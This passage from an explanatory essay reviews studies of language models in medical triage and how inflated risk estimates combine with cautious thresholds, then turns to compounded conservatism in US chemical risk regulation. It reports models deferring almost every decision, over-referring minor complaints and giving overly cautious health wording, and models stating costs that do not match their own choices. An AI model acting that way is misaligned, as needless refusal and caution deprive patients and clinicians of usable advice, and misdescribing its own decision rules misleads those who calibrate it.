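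Whether that is too cautious depends on how bad a miss is. The models' decisions were mostly consistent with a single threshold. In general, 80% to 100% of a configuration's decisions matched those implied by its stated probabilities and inferred cost ratio, so much of the caution came from the threshold. The probabilities may have added more. The researchers inferred each cost ratio from the model's stated risks, so if those were too high, the model was acting more cautiously than its cost ratio suggests.

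The default ratio varied with the amount of reasoning as well as between models. A clinic that switched its software to a faster setting might change how many patients it sends to hospital without realising it. Stating a cost ratio in the prompt helped some models more than others. The GPT and DeepSeek models followed the instruction closely when they could reason first, while the Claude models moved in the right direction but not far enough. The smallest models, when run without reasoning, remained cautious even when told that needless referrals were the worse mistake.

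GPT-5-mini's default cost ratio was also on the cautious side, yet it missed many clear emergencies until the prompt stated how serious a miss would be. If a model sends patients to emergency care at a probability below 50% but still advises a patient to stay home, it has usually estimated a fairly low probability of an emergency for that patient. GPT-5-mini's estimates were therefore too low, at least for the emergencies it missed.

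A model can also be cautious by refusing to decide. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four diagnosis tasks to GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all now old models. Two tasks, on structural heart disease and diabetes, used real patient data. The other two, on fever in children and persistent crying in babies, used statistical models that clinicians had specified. In each case, the AI could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, it gave the probability that the patient had it.

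The option to defer changes the threshold calculation. Let a false alarm cost 1, a miss cost *r* and a deferral cost *d*. If the probability of disease is *p*, then diagnosing the disease has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, ruling it out has an expected cost of *p* × *r*, and deferring always costs *d*. Deferring is cheapest when

*d* / *r* < *p* < 1 − *d*

With a cost ratio of 10 and a deferral cost of 0.5, the model should defer when the probability is between 5% and 50%. If the deferral cost is only 0.05, it should defer between 0.5% and 95%. In some tasks, the models deferred almost every time, as if the deferral cost were close to zero.

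The models became more decisive when the researchers added a probability to the prompt, even when it was the model's own estimate from the earlier, separate conversation. For GPT-5 at its higher reasoning level, the share of decisions consistent with a single set of costs rose from 75% to 100%. Neither the patient nor the model's estimate had changed, so a high estimate of the risk can't explain why the model had deferred so often.

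In a clinic, deferring has a downside. If the software's only output is a recommendation that a specialist decide, a nurse has no probability to compare with the decision threshold, so the patient waits or has another test.

Asking a model how cautious it is does not work well either. When Yamin and colleagues asked the models what costs they would use in these diagnosis tasks, every model rated a miss as worse, relative to a false alarm, than its decisions implied. The costs stated by GPT-5 at minimal reasoning predicted only 24% of its decisions, while choosing at random among the three options would have predicted about a third. Costs inferred from its behaviour matched 82%, but the researchers had fitted them to the same decisions, which inflates the figure. A hospital that set its own threshold based on the model's stated cost ratio could therefore adjust for caution that the model was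 not applying.

### Missed emergencies

Some AI systems are not cautious enough. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels of care for a patient: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. They looked at its decisions and did not ask for probabilities.

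ChatGPT Health recommended care that was too urgent in 83 of 128 responses about people who could safely have stayed at home. Most of these recommendations were one level too high, and none sent the patient to the emergency department. The service also understated risk, telling the patient to see a doctor in a day or two in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies. It was much more accurate in cases of intermediate urgency. It was right 93% of the time for patients who needed to see a doctor within weeks, and 77% of the time for those who needed one within 24 to 48 hours.

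ChatGPT Health overstated the urgency of some minor complaints and understated the urgency of some emergencies. A system that inflated every patient's risk would also send more people with minor complaints to a doctor, but it would catch more emergencies. Yamin and colleagues inferred a reluctance to refer people needlessly, which could explain many of the missed emergencies. It does not explain the needless doctor's appointments, because they looked only at whether the patient should go to hospital.

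ChatGPT Health overstated urgency much less often when it was given test results and examination findings. Across all the patients who could have stayed at home, adding this information cut over-triage from 95% to 34%. One of these patients was a 24-year-old with a mild viral sore throat. Given only the symptoms, ChatGPT Health made too urgent a recommendation in 13 of 16 versions. When the description included a negative test for strep (a bacterial infection) and a normal white blood cell count, it correctly advised staying at home in all 16. People asking about a sore throat at home rarely have test results, so the 95% figure may be closer to what they experience. However, it may be reasonable to advise someone to get tested when the answer depends on the test.

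The 64 responses about emergencies covered only two medical situations, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The service missed no emergencies in another 128 responses about textbook cases such as stroke and meningitis. OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service, according to Pulse, a news site for health professionals. People do normally describe their symptoms in a conversation, but the test allowed only one answer from a fixed list.

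A later study let chatbots answer in their own words instead of using the fixed list. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots in July 2026. Lung doctors then judged how urgently each answer told the patient to seek care, without knowing which chatbot had written it. They accepted a range of advice where more than one recommendation was reasonable.

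| Model | Under-triage (of 150) | Over-triage (of 150) | Emergencies under-triaged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 11 | 11 |

ChatGPT-5.5 over-triaged and under-triaged about equally often, and the other two chatbots under-triaged more often. A system designed to treat under-triage as ten times as bad as over-triage should usually over-triage far more often than it under-triages. But the researchers chose emergencies for a third of the questions. In ordinary use, most people who ask about a cough are not in danger, so over-triage would probably make up a larger share of the mistakes. The study measured only recommendations, not probabilities.

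*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026) tested six models on 50 written cases, half of which needed immediate emergency care. The models gave the right level of care 89% of the time. They generally recognised the emergencies, and had more trouble distinguishing patients who needed a routine appointment from those who could stay at home.

The same model can look cautious or careless depending on the question it is given. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model designed to give probabilities for a fixed list of actions, at 135 points in patients' stories where a doctor might have to give advice. At 37 of these points, the patient had not yet said enough for anyone to advise them safely. When the options were to ask for more information or recommend one of three levels of care, Jev asked for more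 information at only 3 of the 37, and asked unnecessarily at 1 of the other 98.

The researchers then asked Jev a yes-or-no question, whether the information was sufficient. This time it correctly answered no at 36 of the 37 points where something was missing, but it also answered no at 54 of the other 98. The patients' stories had not changed, so whether Jev appears reckless or far too cautious depends on which result one looks at.

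You and colleagues also gave Jev and four general-purpose language models 453 conversations about whether someone needed emergency care. Doctors had classed 134 of these as not emergencies, and each model wrongly recommended immediate emergency care in at most 6 of them (4.5%), far below the 12% to 28% that Yamin and colleagues found. The two studies used different cases, and they also allowed different answers. You and colleagues let the models answer that the need for emergency care depended on missing details, while Yamin and colleagues required a yes or no. An unsure model that is limited to yes or no may recommend emergency care mainly because it has no better way to express doubt.

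You et al. asked the models for probabilities and checked whether each model was right as often as its confidence in its chosen action implied. They did not measure whether the models overstated risk. As with the German emergency visits, a model could fail the check by being too sure that a patient was safe.

### Cautious wording

An answer may frighten someone even if it doesn't exaggerate a probability or recommend the wrong care. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers have trained language models to be so cautious that their health answers can do harm. They call this over-alignment. They worry most about people with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, who may respond to a cautious answer by checking their symptoms repeatedly, cleaning until they damage their skin, or seeking tests they don't need. They also suspect that some of the caution is there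 to protect companies from liability, much as The Weather Channel is usually said to have overstated the chance of rain to avoid being blamed for unexpected showers.

Their evidence is limited. In August 2025 they asked ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model 21 questions based on the concerns of two people in the group with experience of obsessive-compulsive disorder. One of the researchers labelled the answers without being shown which model had written each one. A second person labelled ten of them, and the two agreed only moderately. On whether an answer encouraged "what if" thinking, they agreed no more than they would by chance. The researchers also chose to look only for excessive caution, not for answers that were too relaxed.

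The argument has support beyond those 21 questions. Guo and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Wong and colleagues of two AI search tools, Google AI Overview and Perplexity. When people asked about the complications of medical procedures, the tools mentioned that the complications were rare in at most 5% of their answers. Even if every complication listed is real, a patient who reads a list of ten with no frequencies has to guess how likely they are, and may guess far too high. Giving the frequencies would remedy this. A calibration test would not detect the problem, because the tools never stated a probability.

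### Training for caution

Older models seemed cautious in some of their choices. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2024) reported that ChatGPT overprescribed emergency care when asked whether to admit patients, order X-rays or other scans, and prescribe antibiotics. It was also less accurate than a trainee doctor. ChatGPT has changed a lot since then, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

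In an experiment from the same year, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng found that training language models to behave ethically made them more cautious about investments. Guo and colleagues cite this as a sign that alignment can discourage worthwhile risks. The experiment shows that the models made more cautious choices, but not that they overestimated risk, since a model can learn to invest less without changing its estimate of the risk.

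Whether preference training inflates probabilities remains an open question, because none of these studies trained a model to be more cautious and then compared its probabilities with outcomes. Some small models do change their stated probabilities when a prompt mentions the consequences of errors, but the prompt causes that change, which could also occur in a model that nobody had trained to be cautious.

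## How the same cost gets counted twice

Suppose an advisor overstates risk, and the nurse who reads its estimates already uses a low threshold for sending patients in because she fears missing an emergency. The two allowances multiply, so she may send in patients whom she would have left at home with either one alone.

### The effective cost ratio

The advisor reports *k* times the true odds, *o*, and the nurse acts when the reported odds reach 1 to *r*. As in the comparison of the two clinics, she therefore acts when *o* reaches 1 / (*k* × *r*). The product *k* × *r* is the effective cost ratio, the one on which the advisor and the nurse together act. As a probability, the threshold on true risk is

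*p* = 1 / (1 + *k* × *r*)

If *k* and *r* are both 10, the effective cost ratio is 100, and the threshold falls from 1/11 (9.1%) to 1/101 (about 1%). The nurse still thinks she is acting at 9.1%, because that is the lowest number on her screen at which she acts.

In that example, the developers multiplied the odds by exactly the number of times worse a miss is than a false alarm. When *k* equals *r*, the effective cost ratio is *r* squared, which greatly increases strong caution but adds little to mild caution.

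| Cost ratio *r* | Threshold with a calibrated advisor | Threshold on true risk when *k* = *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 20% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 0.25% |

The formula assumes that *k* is the same at every level of risk. If it varies, the value that matters is the one near the threshold, so a model can overstate many risks and still make its user less cautious. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) has a medical screening example with a cost ratio of 2, which puts the threshold at one third. An overconfident model triples the logarithm of the odds, which pushes every estimate away from 50%. It turns a true risk of 40% into an estimate of 23%, and the patient goes without treatment. The model also exaggerates every risk above 50%, but those patients would be treated anyway. In effect,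 patients are treated only if their true risk is above about 44%, as if the cost ratio were about 1.3 instead of 2.

### A thousand patients

To see how much harm overstating the risk does, suppose 1,000 people call the advice line and 52 of them have an emergency. The nurse's cost ratio is 10, so a miss has a cost of 10 and a needless referral has a cost of 1. The callers fall into four groups.

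| Patients | True risk | Emergencies | Reported risk if *k* = 3 | Reported risk if *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 2% | 14 | 5.8% | 16.9% |
| 200 | 5% | 10 | 13.6% | 34.5% |
| 80 | 20% | 16 | 42.9% | 71.4% |
| 20 | 60% | 12 | 81.8% | 93.8% |

The nurse refers everyone whose reported risk is at least 9.1%.

| Advice | Referrals | Needless referrals | Missed emergencies | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
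| Calibrated (*k* = 1) | 100 | 72 | 24 | 312 |
| Inflated, *k* = 3 | 300 | 262 | 14 | 402 |
| Inflated, *k* = 10 | 1,000 | 948 | 0 | 948 |
| None (refer nobody) | 0 | 0 | 52 | 520 |

Even with calibrated advice, the nurse misses 24 emergencies. To catch the 14 among the lowest-risk callers, she would have to send in 686 people who did not need to go, and she considers 14 misses only as bad as 140 needless trips.

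With *k* = 3, she also refers the 200 patients at 5% risk. This catches 10 more emergencies, saving 100, but adds 190 needless referrals, so she ends up 90 worse off. With *k* = 10, she refers everybody, which is much worse than switching the advisor off and referring nobody.

The same 300 referrals would be right for a nurse who really thought a miss was 30 times as bad as a false alarm. That view isn't absurd, but nobody in this clinic holds it.

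The cost rises in two jumps. The group at 5% crosses the nurse's threshold when *k* reaches 1.9, and the group at 2% crosses it when *k* reaches 4.9. An inflation factor of about 1.4, like the one in the Turkish intensive care study, would change no decisions here.

The clinic could easily overlook the middle case, *k* = 3. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, shows that advice does better than treating nobody exactly when the share of real cases among the people it selects is above the decision threshold. With *k* = 3, 38 of the 300 referred patients (12.7%) have an emergency. This is well above the 9.1% threshold, so a manager who checked only this figure would conclude that the referrals were worthwhile. They are worthwhile on average, but the average combines 100 patients who clearly needed to go with 200 who should have stayed at home. To find those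 200, the manager would have to look separately at the patients whose reported risk was only a little above the threshold.

### What limits the harm

Once the nurse is referring everyone, further inflation changes nothing, so the cost is 948 whether *k* is 10 or 1,000. A wrongly referred patient also adds at most 1 to the total, the cost of one needless referral, whereas a wrongly reassured patient can add up to 10. Inflation still does a lot of damage in this example because so many callers are at low risk.

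Whether referring everyone is worse than referring nobody depends on how common emergencies are. The two policies break even when the share of people with the condition equals the threshold, according to Hoessly's formulas. Here 5.2% of callers have an emergency, which is below the 9.1% threshold, so referring nobody costs less. If 12% had one, referring all 1,000 would cost 880 and referring none would cost 1,200. In that population, an advisor that ranked patients sensibly could not do worse than no referrals, however much it inflated their risks, though it could still do worse than a calibrated advisor.

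Real models have passed the break-even point. van den Goorbergh and colleagues also measured the net benefit, a standard score that credits each real case found and subtracts each needless treatment, weighted by its relative cost, for their ovarian tumour models. (In the example above, net benefit is proportional to 520 minus the expected cost.) The models trained on balanced data had negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% or higher, so using them was worse than treating nobody. About 21% of the tumours in the test data were malignant. A doctor with a threshold of 30% has a cost ratio of about 2.3. Because these models overstated the odds roughly fourfold, that doctor would start treating at a true risk of only about 10%.

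*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) cites a similar problem with the Framingham heart disease score. In a study of British patients by Collins and Altman, the score overestimated risk in both men and women, and using it became harmful at thresholds of about 20% and above.

Inflation also changes no decisions if no patient's true risk lies between the two thresholds, which are 3.2% and 9.1% when *k* = 3. If the 200 patients at 5% had instead been at 3%, the advisor would have reported their risk as 8.5%, and the nurse would have kept them at home. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* makes the related point that net benefit is most sensitive to miscalibration in risks close to the treatment threshold. In its data, poor calibration within individual groups of patients lowered the models' net benefit but had little effect on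 comparisons between models with similar errors. A hospital choosing between two advisors that inflate risk equally might therefore see little difference between them and not learn that both were sending in too many people.

This also affects how researchers should test advisors. A test made up of obvious emergencies and obvious colds has few patients between the thresholds, so even an advisor that badly overstates risk would do well on it. Overstating the risk would often change the decision in doubtful cases, which researchers are tempted to leave out because doctors disagree about them.

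The ceiling of 948 may be too low, because it is calculated as if every needless referral did the same harm. An emergency department that expects 100 patients and gets 1,000 will keep sick people waiting. MacGillivray (2019) makes a similar complaint about debates over regulation in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, arguing that philosophers often describe false alarms as only an expense for industry and forget that unnecessary spending takes money from other things that protect people.

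### What the charge of double counting assumes

All of this arithmetic holds whatever caused the inflation. To call it double counting is a stronger charge, because it means that the advisor and the nurse have both made an allowance for one and the same cost. The charge has three premises:

- The inflation stands for the same cost as the threshold.
- The threshold already covers that cost in full.
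- The decision-maker takes the reported number at face value.

Each can be false, and what the clinic should do about the inflation depends on which one it is.

### Is it the same cost?

People seem to factor the harm of missing a risk into their estimates of its probability. *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* (Weber, 1994) describes an experiment in which Weber and Hilton asked people what probability they understood by phrases such as "a slight chance". People who thought they were equally likely to get skin cancer and an upset stomach gave a higher number for "a slight chance" of skin cancer than for "a slight chance" of an upset stomach. Weber's explanation is that people err on the high side because underestimating the risk of cancer could be fatal, while overestimating it leads at worst to some unnecessary monitoring.

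In seven studies reported in *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, Harris (2009) asked people to judge the probability of an event from a picture. They rated bad outcomes as more likely than neutral ones when there was some sign that human action could affect what happened. This supports the idea that the extra probability is a safety margin, since a margin is useful only when someone can act on it.

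Choosing a number this way may be reasonable if nobody else will adjust for how bad an error would be. It becomes double counting when the person passes the number to somebody who applies a low threshold for the same reason.

Language models could do this too. In their training experiments, Yamin and colleagues asked six small models for the probability of an event, then asked again with the same evidence plus the costs of each kind of error. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, their probabilities moved by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain. The researchers measured only the size of these shifts, so the models may not have been erring on the side of caution. But if a model raised a 5% risk by 16 points, *k* would be about 5.

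A hospital could do this by accident. Suppose it wants sensible recommendations, so it writes in the advisor's prompt that a miss is ten times as bad as a needless referral. It also trains its nurses to act at a probability of 9.1%, the threshold that follows from the same ratio. If the prompt raises the probabilities the nurses see, the hospital has counted the factor of 10 twice.

Sometimes the inflation does not reflect any cost, as when a developer balances the training data because the disease is rare. The effective cost ratio is still *k* × *r*, but the inflation is a technical error, so debating values would not help fix it.

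An advisor may also inflate a risk because of a cost to someone other than the person it advises. Harris describes a man, Andy, deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Getting wet would cost him 100 and carrying the umbrella costs him 10, so he should take it when the chance of rain is above 10%. Suppose he saw a same-day forecast of 20% from The Weather Channel in the years when it rained after only 5.5% of such forecasts. He would have carried the umbrella at a cost of 10, when leaving it at home had an expected cost of 5.5. If the channel raised its forecasts to avoid complaints, the inflation reflected the channel's own cost and did not count Andy's cost of getting wet a second time.

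A better argument for inflating the risk is that it accounts for a harm the decision-maker forgot. Suppose the nurse's cost ratio of 10 counts deaths from missed emergencies but omits lasting disability, which would add another 5. The full cost ratio is 15, so the right inflation factor is 1.5. An advisor that multiplied the odds by 5 to allow for disability would raise the effective cost ratio to 50. Even an advisor that has noticed a real omission can easily overshoot, because it is multiplying to account for a harm that should be added.

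A single inflation factor also can't easily represent a cost that varies between decisions. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that checks credit card payments for fraud. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if it was fraudulent and loses $20 in goodwill if it was not. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $2,000 payment when it is above about 3%. These thresholds already account for the size of the payment. An advisor that overstates the odds of fraud threefold triples the effective cost ratio for both payments, so the bank starts refusing the $100 payment when the actual probability of fraud is about 6%.

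MacGillivray makes the same point about floods. A government worried about flooding might build a levee, improve its evacuation plans or move a town. Overestimating the risk would do very different harm in each case, so whoever estimates it cannot know how much caution to add without knowing what the government might do.

Finally, the extra caution could be an allowance for the advisor's own errors. Rothblum and Yona consider a decision-maker who knows that the estimates could be wrong by as much as *α* at any level of risk, but not in which direction. They look for the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the most that the decision-maker could lose compared with the best threshold in hindsight. If the ordinary threshold *t* lies between *α* and 1 − *α*, it should stay where it is. If it lies between *α*/2 and *α*, it should fall to

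2*t* − *α*

If *t* is below *α*/2, the decision-maker should act on everyone. The nurse's *t* is 9.1%, and she should keep that threshold if the estimates could be wrong by 5 percentage points. She should lower it to 8.2% if they could be wrong by 10 points, and to 3.2% if they could be wrong by 15. An inflation factor of 3 would also put the threshold at 3.2%, so it could be defended as this kind of margin only if the advisor might be wrong by about 15 points, which is more than the threshold she started with.

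Rothblum and Yona tried a related rule, based on average error, on data from 2,159 patients with brain injuries. The rule helped when the model was trained on few patients. With more training data, assuming a large error made the decisions worse, because it discarded useful predictions. The rule is also meant for errors that could be in either direction. If the nurse knows that the advisor triples the odds, she should raise her threshold for reported risk to 23%, not lower it.

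### Does the threshold cover the whole cost?

Inflating the risk estimate can improve decisions if the threshold is too high. For example, a program with a fixed threshold of 50% acts at a true risk of 9.1% if its developer multiplies the odds by 10. Elkan proved a rule for adjusting the training data to suit any fixed threshold. The developer divides the odds at the desired threshold by the odds at the fixed one, then multiplies the number of training examples without the event by the result. In this example, that means keeping one in ten of the patients who had no emergency.

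In the example with 1,000 patients, a program that used calibrated estimates and a threshold of 50% would refer only the 20 patients at 60% risk and miss 40 emergencies, at a total cost of 408. With *k* = 10, the reported risk of the 80 patients at 20% rises to 71%, so the program refers them too and the cost falls to 312, the lowest in the example. The same inflation raises the cost from 312 to 948 for a nurse whose threshold is 9.1%. Elkan's rule gives a factor of 1 when the fixed threshold is already the desired one, so the developer should leave the data unchanged.

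Some decision-makers allow for only part of the cost of a miss. If the full cost ratio is *r* but the decision-maker acts on a lower one, *s*, the advisor can make up the difference by multiplying the odds by *r*/*s*. If a nurse uses a ratio of 5 when she should use 10, the advisor needs to double the odds, and any further inflation makes her too cautious. No single factor will be right for an advisor that serves many clinics, because some nurses will have allowed for the whole cost of a miss and others for half of it.

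Some philosophers doubt that a threshold can account for the whole cost of error. MacGillivray thinks that risk assessors should aim only at accuracy and leave the costs of error to an explicit analysis of the decision. *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, a published reply to him, argues that scientific work involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. An advisor's developers face such trade-offs when they decide, for instance, whether a patient who spent one night in hospital as a precaution counts as an emergency in the training data. Their decision affects the estimates, and a nurse cannot undo that by changing her threshold. This is a good reason to tell her how the developers defined an emergency, but not to multiply the odds, because once the definition is settled there is a correct frequency for the advisor to report.

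### Does anyone take the number at face value?

A nurse who has used the advisor for a month may notice that most of its 15% patients are fine, and start to discount what it reports. Suppose she removes a share *d* of the inflation, measured on the logarithm of the odds. The advisor has added log *k* to the true value, and she takes away *d* × log *k*, which leaves

log(believed odds) = log *o* + (1 − *d*) × log *k*

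believed odds = *k*^(1 − *d*) × *o*

She acts when the believed odds reach 1 to *r*, so the effective cost ratio becomes

*k*^(1 − *d*) × *r*

If *d* is 0, she takes the number at face value and the ratio is *k* × *r*, as before. If *d* is 1, she removes all the inflation and acts on her own cost ratio. On this scale, removing half of a tenfold inflation means dividing the reported odds by the square root of 10, about 3.2. The table shows the results for the 1,000 patients when *k* and *r* are both 10.

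| Share removed (*d*) | Effective cost ratio | Threshold on true risk | Referrals | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.0% | 1,000 | 948 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 3.1% | 300 | 402 |
| 1 | 10 | 9.1% | 100 | 312 |
| 1.5 | 3.2 | 24% | 20 | 408 |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 20 | 408 |

Removing half of the inflation eliminates most of the extra cost. The nurse's correction doesn't have to be exact, because any *d* between about 0.72 and 1.4 leads to the same 100 referrals. Above that range, she over-corrects and isn't cautious enough. She keeps the 80 patients at 20% risk at home, and 16 of them have an emergency.

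Software can make the correction when someone has recorded the outcomes. In their simulations, van den Goorbergh and colleagues divided all the odds by the same number. The odds had typically been overstated at least 90-fold, and the correction brought them to within about 7% of the correct values. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* applied the same method to a model that predicts coronary artery damage in Kawasaki disease, an illness that inflames the blood vessels. Copying rare cases had made the model predict about 18 times as many events as occurred. After the correction, the predicted and observed totals matched. But the 95% interval for the ratio of observed to predicted events ran from 0.5 to 2, so the corrected risks could still have been about half or twice what they should have been.

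A nurse without such records has to guess *k*, and a bad guess can do as much harm as no correction. Suppose the advisor triples the odds, but she thinks it multiplies them by 10 and divides by 10. Her effective cost ratio is then 3 and her threshold is 25%. The total cost is 408, slightly more than the 402 that results from taking the numbers at face value. If the advisor is calibrated, there is no inflation to remove, and *d* has no meaning. Dividing the odds by 3 would still raise her threshold to 23%, so she would again keep the patients at 20% risk at home, and the cost would rise from 312 to 408. A general warning to staff that AI systems exaggerate danger could have this effect in any clinic whose advisor doesn't exaggerate.

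## How margins multiply over many steps: the dispute in risk regulation

The nurse and her advisor make only two allowances for error between them. An official estimate of the cancer risk from a chemical can contain many more, because the evidence has many gaps and assessors have usually filled them with assumptions that raise the estimate. The officials who receive it are often cautious too, sometimes because the law requires it. American regulation of carcinogens is the best-documented case of cautious assessors reporting to cautious decision-makers, and experts have argued about it for 40 years.

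### Assessors and managers

Regulators call the advisor's job risk assessment (estimating how much harm a substance does) and the decision-maker's job risk management (choosing what to do about it). A National Research Council committee set out this division in 1983. As the National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* explains, the committee wanted assessments to be as accurate as possible. It also accepted that when there was no scientific reason to prefer one assumption over another, assessors might reasonably build caution into the estimate by choosing the assumption that led to the highest risk.

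Risk managers also had instructions to be careful. The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* (1994) notes that for many years the Clean Air Act required limits on air pollutants to leave "an ample margin of safety". In 1987 a federal court added that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could set a limit below the level already judged safe, because risk assessment has inherent limitations. Assessors also chose high assumptions because of those limitations, so the same uncertainty could lower the limit twice.

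### A chain of cautious assumptions

Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), described how this worked at the EPA. The two Harvard policy scholars found that the agency's political leaders rarely saw a range of estimates or the most likely one. They usually saw only a "plausible upper bound", a figure that the true risk was almost certain not to exceed. Most of them knew this, but few realised how many separate steps had pushed the figure up. These are some of the steps:

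| Step | Cautious choice | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Early figures for benzene from one type of chemical plant | About 5 times the EPA's final figure |
| Spread through the air | Using Pittsburgh's weather to represent all the plants | More than 50% too high on average, according to the industry |
| Fitting a curve to animal data | Using the 95% upper limit instead of the best fit | Usually 2 to 3 times higher |
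| Converting a mouse's dose to a person's | Scaling by surface area instead of weight | About 13 times higher |
| Going from high doses to low ones | Assuming that risk is proportional to dose | Often hundreds or thousands of times higher than other models |

The last two rows compare methods, and nobody knew which was right, so a high estimate from one of them is not necessarily an overestimate. The estimates in the first two rows are more clearly mistakes, because better data later gave lower figures.

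Several modest exaggerations can multiply into a very large one. If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and assessors set each at twice its expected value, the estimate will be 2⁵ = 32 times too high. For small risks, the inflation factor is also about 32, so a regulator with a cost ratio of 10 who accepted the estimate without correcting it would act on an effective ratio of about 320.

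The range of defensible answers can be far wider than that. Nichols and Zeckhauser cite an analysis of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, in which experts considered just two options for each of three assumptions. The highest risk estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. The standard procedure would have given the regulator an estimate near the top of that range.

### How extreme the product is

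Critics sometimes overstated how much compounded margins exaggerate risk. If each of five inputs has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that their product is too low can be much higher than 0.05⁵ (about 1 in 3 million). Finkel, in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989), pointed out that this figure counts only the cases in which all five inputs are too low at once. The product can also be too low when one input is much too low and the other four are somewhat too high.

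The correct calculation is short if the inputs are independent and lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow the normal bell curve. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, analysed products of this kind. Suppose there are *n* inputs, and the logarithm of each has the same standard deviation, *σ*. The 95th percentile of a normal curve is 1.645 standard deviations above its middle. Multiplying the inputs adds their logarithms, so setting every input at its 95th percentile puts the logarithm of the product *n* × 1.645*σ* above its middle. The standard deviation of the sum grows more slowly, to √*n* × *σ*, because independent errors partly cancel. The number of standard deviations above the middle, or z-score, is therefore

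*z* = (*n* × 1.645*σ*) / (√*n* × *σ*) = 1.645 × √*n*

The *σ* cancels, so the percentile depends only on the number of inputs. It is about 99.8% for three inputs and about 99.99% for five. The chance that the five-input estimate is too low is about 1 in 8,500, much higher than 1 in 3 million.

A percentile doesn't show how much too high the estimate is. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, therefore used a second measure, *F*. This is the estimate made from 95th-percentile inputs divided by the true 95th percentile of the risk. If each input's 95th percentile is *b* times its median, then the estimate is *b*ⁿ times the median risk, and the true 95th percentile is *b* to the power √*n* times the median risk. Dividing one by the other gives

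*F* = *b*^(*n* − √*n*)

| Inputs set at the 95th percentile | Percentile of the product | Chance that the estimate is too low | *F* if *b* = 2 | *F* if *b* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 in 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 99.0% | 1 in 100 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 1 in 460 | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 99.99% | 1 in 8,500 | 6.8 | 85 |

With five inputs, the percentile is the same in both columns, but the estimate is about 7 times too high in one and 85 times too high in the other. Cullen also examined five published simulations and found that the compounding was dramatic in some cases and slight in others. Real assessments often use average values for some inputs, such as body weight, which reduces the compounding. It is also smaller when errors tend to occur together. If all the inputs were perfectly correlated, multiplying their 95th percentiles would give the 95th percentile of the risk.

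### Cleaning up waste sites

The Superfund program, which cleans up hazardous waste sites, provided real cases. In *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, Burmaster and Harris (1993) argued that the EPA had already decided how cautious to be. Cleanups were to leave an added cancer risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, with no more than 5% to 10% of the people exposed facing a risk above the goal. The agency then told assessors to use assumptions that, when multiplied, protected people far more than these limits required.

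One of their examples was chloroform in soil that people might swallow. *Monte Carlo Simulation in Environmental Risk Assessment* (Poulter, 1998) reports the figures. New Jersey's environmental agency had calculated a risk of 8.3 in a million, using upper-bound values for three inputs. Burmaster and Harris instead ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their likely ranges. The 95th percentile of the results was 0.95 in a million, so *F* was about 8.7. With a goal of 1 in a million, the soil would need a cleanup only under the agency's figure.

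A larger sample suggests that the choice between cautious and mean inputs often matters. Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997), in *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, analysed 141 Superfund sites and found that the EPA's cautious inputs produced risk estimates 27 times as high as mean values did. With mean values, cleanup would have been optional at more than 40% of the sites that required it.

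Other analyses found much less compounding. Poulter cites a 1994 study by Smith in which the EPA's method gave figures close to the 95th percentile at one Superfund site. The EPA's *Use of Monte Carlo Simulation in Risk Assessments* gives an example in which the standard estimate fell between the 95th and 99th percentiles, which the agency's regional office considered "appropriately protective as intended". The disagreement may reflect differences between sites, in which case no single correction would suit them all.

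The EPA's simulation varied people's exposure, such as how much soil they swallow, but used a fixed figure for how strongly the chemical causes cancer, which is one of the largest sources of doubt. If that figure was ten times too high, every percentile in the simulation would be ten times too high.

### Misordered priorities

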